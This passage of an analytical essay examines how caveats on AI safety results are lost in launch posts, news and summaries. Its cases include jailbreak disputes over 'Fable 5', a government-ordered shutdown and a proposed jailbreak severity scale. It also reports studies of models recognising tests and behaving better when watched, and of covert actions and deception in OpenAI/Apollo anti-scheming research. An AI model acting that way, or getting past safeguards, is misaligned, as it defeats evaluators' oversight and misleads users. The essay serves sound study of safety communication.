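None of the seven mentioned AISI's progress or that most of the bug bounty took place on another model. Three kept the caveat about harmless requests, which matters most to paying customers. This is a small sample, and some reporters did better. VKTR, for example, mentioned the 1,000 hours in the same sentence as Anthropic's view that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is likely impossible.

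Some reports also broadened the claims. SecurityWeek wrote that outside red-teaming "failed to uncover critical bypasses", which covers more than universal jailbreaks and is hard to reconcile with the Firefox result. The Decoder reported Fable 5's success rate on offensive hacking tasks as zero but omitted the caption's note that nobody had tried to evade the safeguards. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggests that Anthropic had removed the abilities, when it had put a filter in front of them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, which advises corporate buyers, reduced the evidence to a table entry saying that Anthropic's testing "found no universal jailbreaks".

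Reporters may not be responsible for all of this. ITPro quotes a company statement that outside red-teaming organisations "also failed to find universal jailbreaks". The equivalent sentence in the launch post also mentions AISI's progress. Anthropic may have sent journalists the shorter version, without that caveat.

### When is a jailbreak not a jailbreak?

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives.

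Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and get meaningful help from the model with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. According to the company, Pliny had only persuaded the model to continue after it refused, and the classifiers work separately from the model. It added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

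If Anthropic was right about the answers, Pliny had shown little that was dangerous. But Anthropic was using a narrower definition of a jailbreak than it used elsewhere. A footnote in its launch post contrasts universal jailbreaks with "more minor jailbreaks" that work only in limited contexts. In the system card, anything that unblocks one hacking task counts as a task-specific jailbreak. Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and included training the model to decline dangerous requests among those safeguards. By that definition, Pliny had probably found a jailbreak, though a minor one.

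Anthropic could have avoided much of this argument by replying, "This is a minor jailbreak. It got past the model's refusals but not the classifiers, and we found no dangerous information in the answers." Denying that it was a jailbreak invited people to argue about the word instead of the more important question of what the answers would allow someone to do.

### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

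The order arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employs, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

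The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics. The company believed officials had heard about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said the officials had given it only verbal evidence. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had identified a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement, published on the day of the order, did not mention that code.

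Anthropic argued that the finding revealed no dangerous new ability. It said that Opus 4.8 and two models from other companies could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. This is good evidence that the examples in the report did not require Fable 5. It doesn't show what the same technique might have produced on harder targets, although Anthropic said the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

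The cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris also thought the alarm was misplaced. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she described the behaviour as "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. According to a longer argument on Willison's blog, defenders need models to find a flaw, fix it and test the repair, and removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

Amazon's researchers reported a bypass, and Amazon then worked with Anthropic and the government to review it. Anthropic does not say in its account whether Amazon thought the finding justified a shutdown.

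These positions are easier to reconcile given that Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique got past the block on requests in this margin but not on the dangerous ones. The researchers were therefore right that they had got past a safeguard, and Moussouris could also be right that the model was doing useful defensive work. An official who heard only that someone had "bypassed the safeguards" could not have known how far the bypass went.

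### The demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass

Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard that "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to every leading company. Such a standard would require safeguards that nobody can bypass, which no company has shown it can build. AISI wrote in its trends report that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. A government that wants to stop leading companies from releasing new models should say so, because a rule about jailbreaks would imply that a careful company could comply.

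The case for a temporary pause is stronger. Anthropic had said that the model could cause serious damage without safeguards, and a major technology company had reported to officials that those safeguards had failed in some way. The officials had no agreed method for judging how serious the failure was. Switching the model off while they found out might have been reasonable, although it cut off all the model's users. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

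The same statement also overstated the test results. It named AISI among those who had tested Fable 5 and said no testers had found a universal jailbreak, but left out the progress Anthropic had reported three days earlier. It then said "these tests showed" that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model on the market. AISI had specifically warned against using its work for such comparisons. Anthropic had other evidence for the claim, including its automated tests and an outside partner's finding that Fable 5 was the most robust model it had tested, but neither covered every model on the market.

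Quartz (2026) then reported that the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming and that none had found a universal jailbreak. The article closely follows Anthropic's statement, so this time the caveat was clearly missing before the journalist saw the claim. The statement still included the warning that someone would probably find one eventually.

### "Over 99%" and the return on 1 July

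The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day, with a new classifier that Anthropic said blocked the technique in the Amazon report "in over 99% of cases".

This figure covers one known technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new one. Anthropic didn't give the number of attempts or explain how they differed. If the true rate were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic added that in the remaining cases the model might give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, and the post gives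 no figure for this.

Anthropic worded the claim carefully, and at least one journalist kept its limits. Poireault (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique that prompted the export controls.

In the same post, Anthropic says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and Anthropic doesn't say who attacked the system, for how long or with what success. It would be impressive evidence if CAISI had published it with its methods. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had sent the order, and the praise covers the safeguards in place at the time. Readers can't tell whether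 CAISI thought the order was a mistake or thought the safeguards needed repair despite being extraordinarily strong.

The system card shows a better way to report an outside assessment. Anthropic printed AISI's findings in AISI's own words, including the partial successes and the warning about comparisons.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Software companies already have a common way to describe how serious a vulnerability is, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of something similar for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a technique on four axes:

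| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with tools they already have | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs skill and many attempts | It works almost at once, with little skill |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | It is already public |

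Scorers add up the four scores and convert the total into one of five levels. These run from CJS-0, for findings with no real severity, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, scorers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to stop it.

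On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score zero for capability gain because weaker models produced the same results. That would make it CJS-0, even if anyone could repeat it. A technique that let both novices and experts carry out many kinds of attack that no other model could help with would score highly on the first two axes. The jailbreak that AISI was developing falls somewhere between these cases, although "jailbroken" would describe all three equally well. AISI's jailbreak worked on several kinds of hacking question, but not reliably on long tasks, and its score would depend on how much the answers helped.

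The capability score also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it. A published CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the scorers used for comparison.

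This rule is sensible for judging what one jailbreak adds, but it could hide a growing danger. If every company's model can help with a serious attack, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little, and each company could truthfully report a low score. The scale measures "marginal" risk but not "absolute" risk, in the terms of Anthropic's February risk report. It also adds the axis scores together, so points for being easy to use and already public can offset a low score for capability gain.

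Anthropic has an obvious interest in the scale. It proposed the scale just after it had to withdraw its two newest models over a jailbreak that it considered minor, and the scale would probably give that jailbreak its lowest rating. Its partners in developing the scale include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI products. This doesn't make the scale wrong, and the rule against lowering a calculated level limits one kind of abuse. But a developer could still choose a low capability score at the start. When the result might decide whether a model stays on sale, someone other than the model's developer should assign or check that score.

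The scale is still an early draft, and Anthropic has asked for criticism of it. Anthropic later wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means CJS-4, someone may still have found a jailbreak at CJS-3, so readers need to know the highest level that testers found.

### What better wording could have prevented

Anthropic could have prevented several of the misunderstandings about the launch tests with one paragraph near the top of its post:

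> In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts, over what we estimate was 1,000 hours, to get past safeguards similar to Fable 5's on another model, Opus 4.8. They found two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 itself, got answers to single hacking questions within hours, and is still working on longer tasks. We expect the safeguards to hold for several days against top experts, but we think someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

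Journalists could still have dropped the caveats, but only by cutting them from the main claim, not by missing them in a long post or a system card of more than 300 pages. Anthropic should also have removed "made safe for general use" from its first sentence. City AM's headline was *‘Safe’ version of Anthropic’s Mythos model hits market*, and anyone who accepts that description will reasonably see the next jailbreak as proof that the company was wrong.

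The argument with Pliny was also partly avoidable. If the main text had defined "jailbreak" and the company's spokespeople had used the word the same way, the two sides might still have disagreed, but only about whether the answers were dangerous.

Better wording is much less likely to have prevented the shutdown. US officials had worked with Anthropic on testing before the launch, so they weren't relying on a blog post to learn that Fable 5's safeguards had limits. They lacked a quick, trusted judgement of how serious the Amazon finding was. Willison blamed months of warnings that models able to "craft cyber attacks" are uniquely dangerous, which he thought had left non-technical decision-makers ready to ban useful tools. If he is right, some officials had too little confidence in the safeguards, and a more prominent list of caveats could have worried them more. They would also have needed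 the comparison with weaker models, and Anthropic did not publish its full results until 30 June.

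## Keeping the limits in launch posts, news and summaries

Most of Fable 5's caveats were in the launch post but missing from the news reports. Anthropic's September 2025 launch post for Claude Sonnet 4.5 omitted the most important caveat.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes the model as "the most aligned frontier model we've ever released" and reports less sycophancy, deception and power-seeking. It links to the system card for details but doesn't mention that the model often recognised that it was being tested in the evaluations behind these claims.

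Anthropic put this problem near the top of the card's chapter on alignment. Sonnet 4.5 identified many test settings as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". It refused or voiced suspicion in about 13% of the conversations that Anthropic's automated auditor staged. In AISI's scenarios, it commented on being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, saw unambiguous comments of this kind in 58% of cases, up from 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5, but could not rule out that the model's awareness of the tests was part of the reason.

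Anthropic still had good grounds for saying the model had improved. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model's worst rates of misbehaviour remained lower than those of earlier models, so the comparison in the launch post was probably right. The caveat matters more for predicting how well the model will behave in ordinary use, which is what most readers of a launch post care about.

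News reports then broadened the claim. Engadget's headline, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is Anthropic's safest AI model yet*, replaces "aligned" with "safest", but a model's safety also depends on what it can do. In the same launch post, Anthropic described the older Sonnet 4 as posing a lower risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Engadget had some basis for the word, since the card's abstract reports a "substantially improved safety profile".

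The missing caveat became news about a week after the launch, when Fortune (2025) reported that the model often understands when someone is testing it. Someone who read only Engadget's headline would have a very different impression of the card from someone who read only Fortune's opening. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* includes both the alignment claim and the caveat in its first two sentences, and the launch post could have done the same.

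Anthropic gives the problem more weight in its later cards. In the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish full results from staged scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model recognised these as tests so often that the company did not trust the results. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes the model's increased awareness of tests in its summary of the alignment findings, where whoever writes the launch post is less likely to miss it.

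### A thirtyfold drop in "scheming"

Also in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published a study of training models not to scheme, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals. Because scheming is hard to observe directly, the researchers counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. They tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training.

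OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports these rates:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions in staged tests, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions in staged tests, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but deception in realistic conversations fell by only about half. OpenAI says the two methods differ too much to compare directly, and that it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. The smaller reduction is more relevant to ChatGPT users.

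OpenAI and Apollo both warned that the models might have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the share of samples in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose after training, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. When the researchers edited o3's reasoning, adding such mentions reduced covert actions and removing them increased covert actions.

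These percentages also limit how much of the improvement the mentions could explain, assuming they cover the same tests as the covert action rates. If every sample in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, its rate would have been 4.9%, still far below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the rate would have been 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training, so awareness could account for much of that model's improvement. The effect could be larger for both models if they sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

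Each organisation's post omits something important. OpenAI's post leaves out Apollo's conclusion that the method "is not sufficient for future models" and Apollo's finding that further training raised o4-mini's rate from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo's post leaves out the weaker result from realistic conversations. A reporter would have had to read both posts to learn all the main limits.

Trade publications and news digests varied in which limits they kept. The Rush News' headline, *OpenAI reports 30× drop in AI ‘scheming’ with new alignment method*, gives the number without any limits and presents a fall in covert actions as a fall in scheming. OpenAI had first reported a reduction in covert actions in its post, but further down it also described this as a drop in the models' "scheming propensity".

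The summary in Particle.news' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Find Scheming Across Leading AI Models* restricts the thirtyfold figure to controlled tests and includes the much weaker result from realistic conversations. *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* keeps the warning about test awareness in its key points. Crouse's (2025) *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* hedges its headline with "might".

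A headline can also exaggerate the danger. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* mentions controlled tests in the article but not in the headline. OpenAI had reported "behaviors consistent with scheming in controlled tests" and said it had no evidence that models in use could suddenly begin harmful scheming.

The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) has the best short version. In one sentence, it reports that the method substantially reduces scheming behaviours, that covert actions persist, and that the improvement is partly due to awareness of the tests. Apollo was slightly more tentative on the last point, writing that awareness "appears" to be part of the cause.

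### What health news shows about exaggeration

Health research provides the best evidence of how often news exaggerates and where the exaggeration starts, which a few AI stories can't show. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

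| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claims of cause from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying results from animals, cells or simulations to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration people blame on journalists was therefore already in the press release. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and journalists may have exaggerated the same findings independently. It also measures exaggeration against the journal article, so it misses any overclaim in the article itself.

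Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The pattern held for causal claims, where 82% of news stories exaggerated when the press release did and 16% when it didn't. It also held for animal research, but not for advice. They suspect this was partly because their definition of exaggerated advice would include a sensible warning not to overeat chocolate if the journal article didn't contain one.

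Press officers may believe that exaggeration attracts coverage. Neither study found a statistically significant effect, but neither rules one out. In the 2014 study, 59% of releases with exaggerated advice got into the news, compared with 52% of the others, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6 to 21 percentage points. In all six comparisons across the two studies, exaggerated releases got into the news more often, by between 1 and 12 points. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. This evidence supports telling press officers that any advantage is probably modest, but not that there is none.

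### Changing the press releases

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a trial to test whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news. They worked with nine UK press offices on 312 releases, which led to 2,257 news stories, and randomly chose which releases would get suggested changes. One change matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, for example by using "may" for a correlation. The other added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both, and the press offices could reject any suggestion.

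Comparing the groups as randomised shows the effect of the suggestions. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had set out to correct the release's claims and 52% when they hadn't, a statistically significant difference. The differences for main claims (62% and 60%) and for statements about causality (15% and 10%) were not statistically significant.

The effects look small partly because the groups hardly differed. Many press offices had already become more careful, and they rejected some of the suggested corrections. Release headlines matched the evidence 76% of the time in the groups with suggested corrections, compared with 70% in the other groups.

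Adams and colleagues also compared the releases by their final wording, whichever group they were in. This gives much larger differences:

| What the news contained | When the release had it | When the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about causality | 20% | Under 1% |

These correlations may not be causal, because offices that write careful releases may also choose different studies or deal with different journalists. A causal link is plausible, since journalists read press releases, but the trial directly supports only the small effect on headlines.

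Careful wording did not clearly reduce news coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases made the news both when the researchers had tried to correct the claims and when they hadn't. Of the releases with suggested statements about causality, 53% made the news, compared with 56% of those without them.

About 80% of news stories left out the statement about causality even when the press release included it. A caveat in its own sentence is easy to cut, so authors should put the most important limit in the claim itself.

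These results may not fully apply to AI. A university release usually describes a journal article that outside reviewers have examined, while an AI company often writes both the launch post and the system card, and it also sells the product being evaluated.

### When a language model writes the summary

Many people now ask chatbots to summarise long documents. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a quantity or group, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. The journalist in the invented example changed the tense by writing that the model "does not produce harmful content".

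Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first when Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary and then when they told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
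| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. They also compared some of the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Those experts were writing for other doctors, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with a company's marketing staff.

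Newer models still have related problems. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers as newspaper reports, and used another model to judge whether the rewrite changed how certain the claim sounded. It did in 46% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 56% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 70% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Most of Gemini's changes made the claim sound more certain, as did a smaller majority of Claude's. GPT-5.4 made claims sound less certain about twice as often as more certain.

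Belem and colleagues also told five smaller models to keep the original meaning, add nothing and preserve the level of certainty. The share of changed sentences fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes were about equally likely to strengthen or weaken a claim, which removes the overall bias but doesn't help someone who reads a single summary. These judgements are somewhat uncertain because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain.

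Other studies are more favourable to the models. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 statements that a language model had written about the contributions of research papers. They rated 91.7% as fully supported by the paper and none as unsupported. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* describes a small comparison in which the models made errors about as often as people did. A summary can do well on such checks and still leave out the paper's limits, because the paper can support a statement that is broader than its authors intended.

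A chatbot may also see only part of the document. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. The study tested only one model and a few journals, but its finding is another reason to put the main limit in the abstract. Spitale and Germani (2026) propose in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI tools for reading research should report how much they have removed and how easily readers can recover it.

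### Who gains from a stronger claim

An AI company's launch post is partly an advertisement, so its writers have a reason to put "most aligned" first and leave the problems with the tests to the system card. A frank caveat can also become the focus of news coverage, as it did when Fortune reported on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. But because the launch post had left the caveat out, journalists could present it as something they had discovered.

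Press officers have to attract attention for their employer and may fear that caveats will put journalists off. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* describes journalists who must produce more copy in less time and often use press releases without enough independent checking. A reporter with an hour to cover a launch is unlikely to read a system card of more than 100 pages.

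Researchers share the responsibility, since universities rarely issue a release without the scientists' approval, as Sumner and colleagues point out. In their preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases exaggerated. Researchers at an AI company may find it harder to object to their employer's releases. An outside partner such as Apollo needs the company's permission to see a model's hidden reasoning, which could discourage criticism. In this case, though, Apollo said more plainly than OpenAI did that the method is inadequate for future models.

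These habits can change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that press releases overstated causal claims less often after research on the problem appeared.

### Writing a claim that survives copying

The invented company's launch post describes "our safest model yet, with zero harmful responses in testing". The communications staff could start again by putting the limit inside the headline claim, as early in the sentence as possible, because people often shorten a sentence by cutting the end. They might write:

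> Blunt English requests for harmful help got no usable instructions from a near-final version of our model in 520 attempts.

If an editor cuts everything after "instructions", what remains is still a past-tense sentence about blunt English requests. If the company had put these words last, an editor would probably have cut them first. The company can use the next sentence to give the upper bound and add that nobody tried a jailbreak.

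Next, the staff should find the sentence others are most likely to copy and make sure it is accurate on its own. It is usually the one with the largest number or the strongest comparison. The table shows how this approach could have worked for the two real announcements.

| What people were likely to copy | A version that keeps the main limit |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 is our most aligned model | In tests that it often recognised, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than our earlier models |
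| Training cut scheming thirtyfold | In staged tests, training cut covert actions about thirtyfold; in realistic chats, it cut deception by about half |

Before publishing a post, the staff can test it by asking a colleague who hasn't read the paper to cut it to one sentence, and by asking several chatbots to summarise it several times each. If the shortened versions keep leaving out the limit, the staff should rewrite the claim instead of adding another caveat lower down. They should also check the summaries against the paper themselves, because telling a chatbot to be accurate may not help.

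Reporters need to know about the likely misreading before they write. The company could include a note with the launch materials: "This test does not show that the model never produces harmful content. We tested 520 simple requests in English, and did not test what happens when people rephrase or persist." It should also offer an interview with someone who ran the test. Any shorter statement for journalists should state the same limits as the post, including any unfavourable findings by outside testers.

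Mistakes will still get through, so the company should correct them where people first saw them. Anthropic lists changes at the front of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, even minor ones such as fixing a misnumbered figure. A correction to a safety claim should give the date, the old and new wording, and whether the conclusion has changed. The company should also send the correction to journalists who repeated the error.

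Companies have a strong reason to complain about alarming mistakes in news coverage and ignore flattering ones. The invented company should therefore decide before the launch that it will correct both. When the journalist reports that the model "does not produce harmful content", the company should ask for a correction as quickly as it would if the story had called the model dangerous.

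## Checking whether readers take in the limits

An official may read a caveat that made it into both the launch post and the news story and still conclude that the model is safe. Most research on how caveats change readers' beliefs concerns health news, official statistics and advice from people with something to gain. Several AI experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested warnings to be careful with chatbots, rather than descriptions of the limits of a safety result. Applying any of these findings to system cards therefore involves some guesswork.

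### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Authors often fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers distrust them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does on 4,249 people in four online experiments and on 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK (1,484,000). Some also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and others saw a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no stated uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

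The table pools the four online experiments. Each effect is the difference from a text with no stated uncertainty, divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What people rated | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

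Readers who saw an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" on the BBC website thought the figure slightly less certain, but did not measurably lose trust in it or in the statisticians. These readers had volunteered, and about three-quarters were men. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from 10,519 people shown figures about COVID-19.

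Authors can therefore print a range without losing much trust, but readers may not understand what the range means. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, it did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. The invented team's upper bound is 0.6% if its prompts are independent and 13% if they are not, and readers might react to both in the same way. The team could add that 13% means about one request in eight. It also shouldn't rely on the word "estimated", which had no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought a figure was.

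These experiments covered only uncertainty about a number. Many of the limits in a system card concern the evidence behind the number, for example that a test used only English. Van der Bles and colleagues left that kind of uncertainty to future research.

### Seeing a warning without applying it

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, rewrote whole news stories to remove exaggeration of a drug's benefits or safety. Each trial used ten real stories and had 300 participants from an online community for patients and carers. Participants read either an original story or a rewritten one, then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10.

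| Research behind the story | Original story | Rewritten story | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early human trials without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

The rewriting lowered people's expectations, but the trials can't show which changes were responsible. The researchers altered every headline, added cautions to every story, removed slanted language from 29 of the 30, and cut or changed interviews in more than half. An author who adds one caution below an unchanged headline may not get the same effect.

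The scores for the rewritten stories are also surprisingly high. The standard caution for animal and laboratory studies included the fact that less than 1% of drugs tested at that stage are approved for patients, yet readers of the rewritten stories about these studies still gave the treatment an average of 5.8 out of 10. Approval isn't the same as benefit, but the gap suggests that many readers did not apply the warning to the drug in the story.

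Exaggerated abstracts can mislead even experts. A review, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, describes an experiment in which cancer researchers read trial abstracts with or without exaggeration. Those who read the exaggerated ones rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial, even though they rated the trial as less rigorous.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a warning about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner that stayed above the chat and warned that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warning reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations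 and in its performance by 0.11. It did not significantly change how right people thought they were, or whether they meant to repair the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the AI without reducing its influence, but the evidence for that contrast is weaker than their title suggests. The warning reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08, which is not much less than 0.11. The 95% interval extends to a reduction of 0.19, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that large. It does show that an explicit warning, visible throughout the conversation, had a small effect at most.

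*Safety Nudges* (2026) reports a similar pattern. People rated a chatbot's answers as less consistently correct during a period when they saw warnings, but their overall trust in chatbots stayed the same. The lower ratings might have had another cause, because the study compared one period with the next.

### How candour can raise confidence

Persuasion researchers call a message "two-sided" if it includes points against its own case. Admitting a weakness can make a source more persuasive, because people expect a seller to hide faults. A company could therefore gain credibility by disclosing a minor limitation while leaving out a serious one.

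An honest limitations section might unintentionally have the same effect. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people about short advisory texts, some with disclaimers. A few took the disclaimers on texts about AI as evidence that the system was honest or aware of its limits. These comments are far too little evidence for the claim in the paper's subtitle that disclaimers "create overconfidence".

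The larger experiments suggest that this effect is weak on average. Van der Bles and colleagues never found that stating uncertainty significantly increased trust. Some readers could still have gained confidence while others lost it, leaving the average near zero.

It is reasonable to trust authors more because they are candid, but a mistake to extend that trust to the model. An official might think that careful people must have made a safe product, or that the listed limitations are the only ones. Signs of rigour can also reassure people who don't check them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports that, in an experiment with 4,927 US adults, adding references raised trust in AI search answers whether or not the references were valid. A long limitations section could similarly reassure someone who notices it but doesn't read it.

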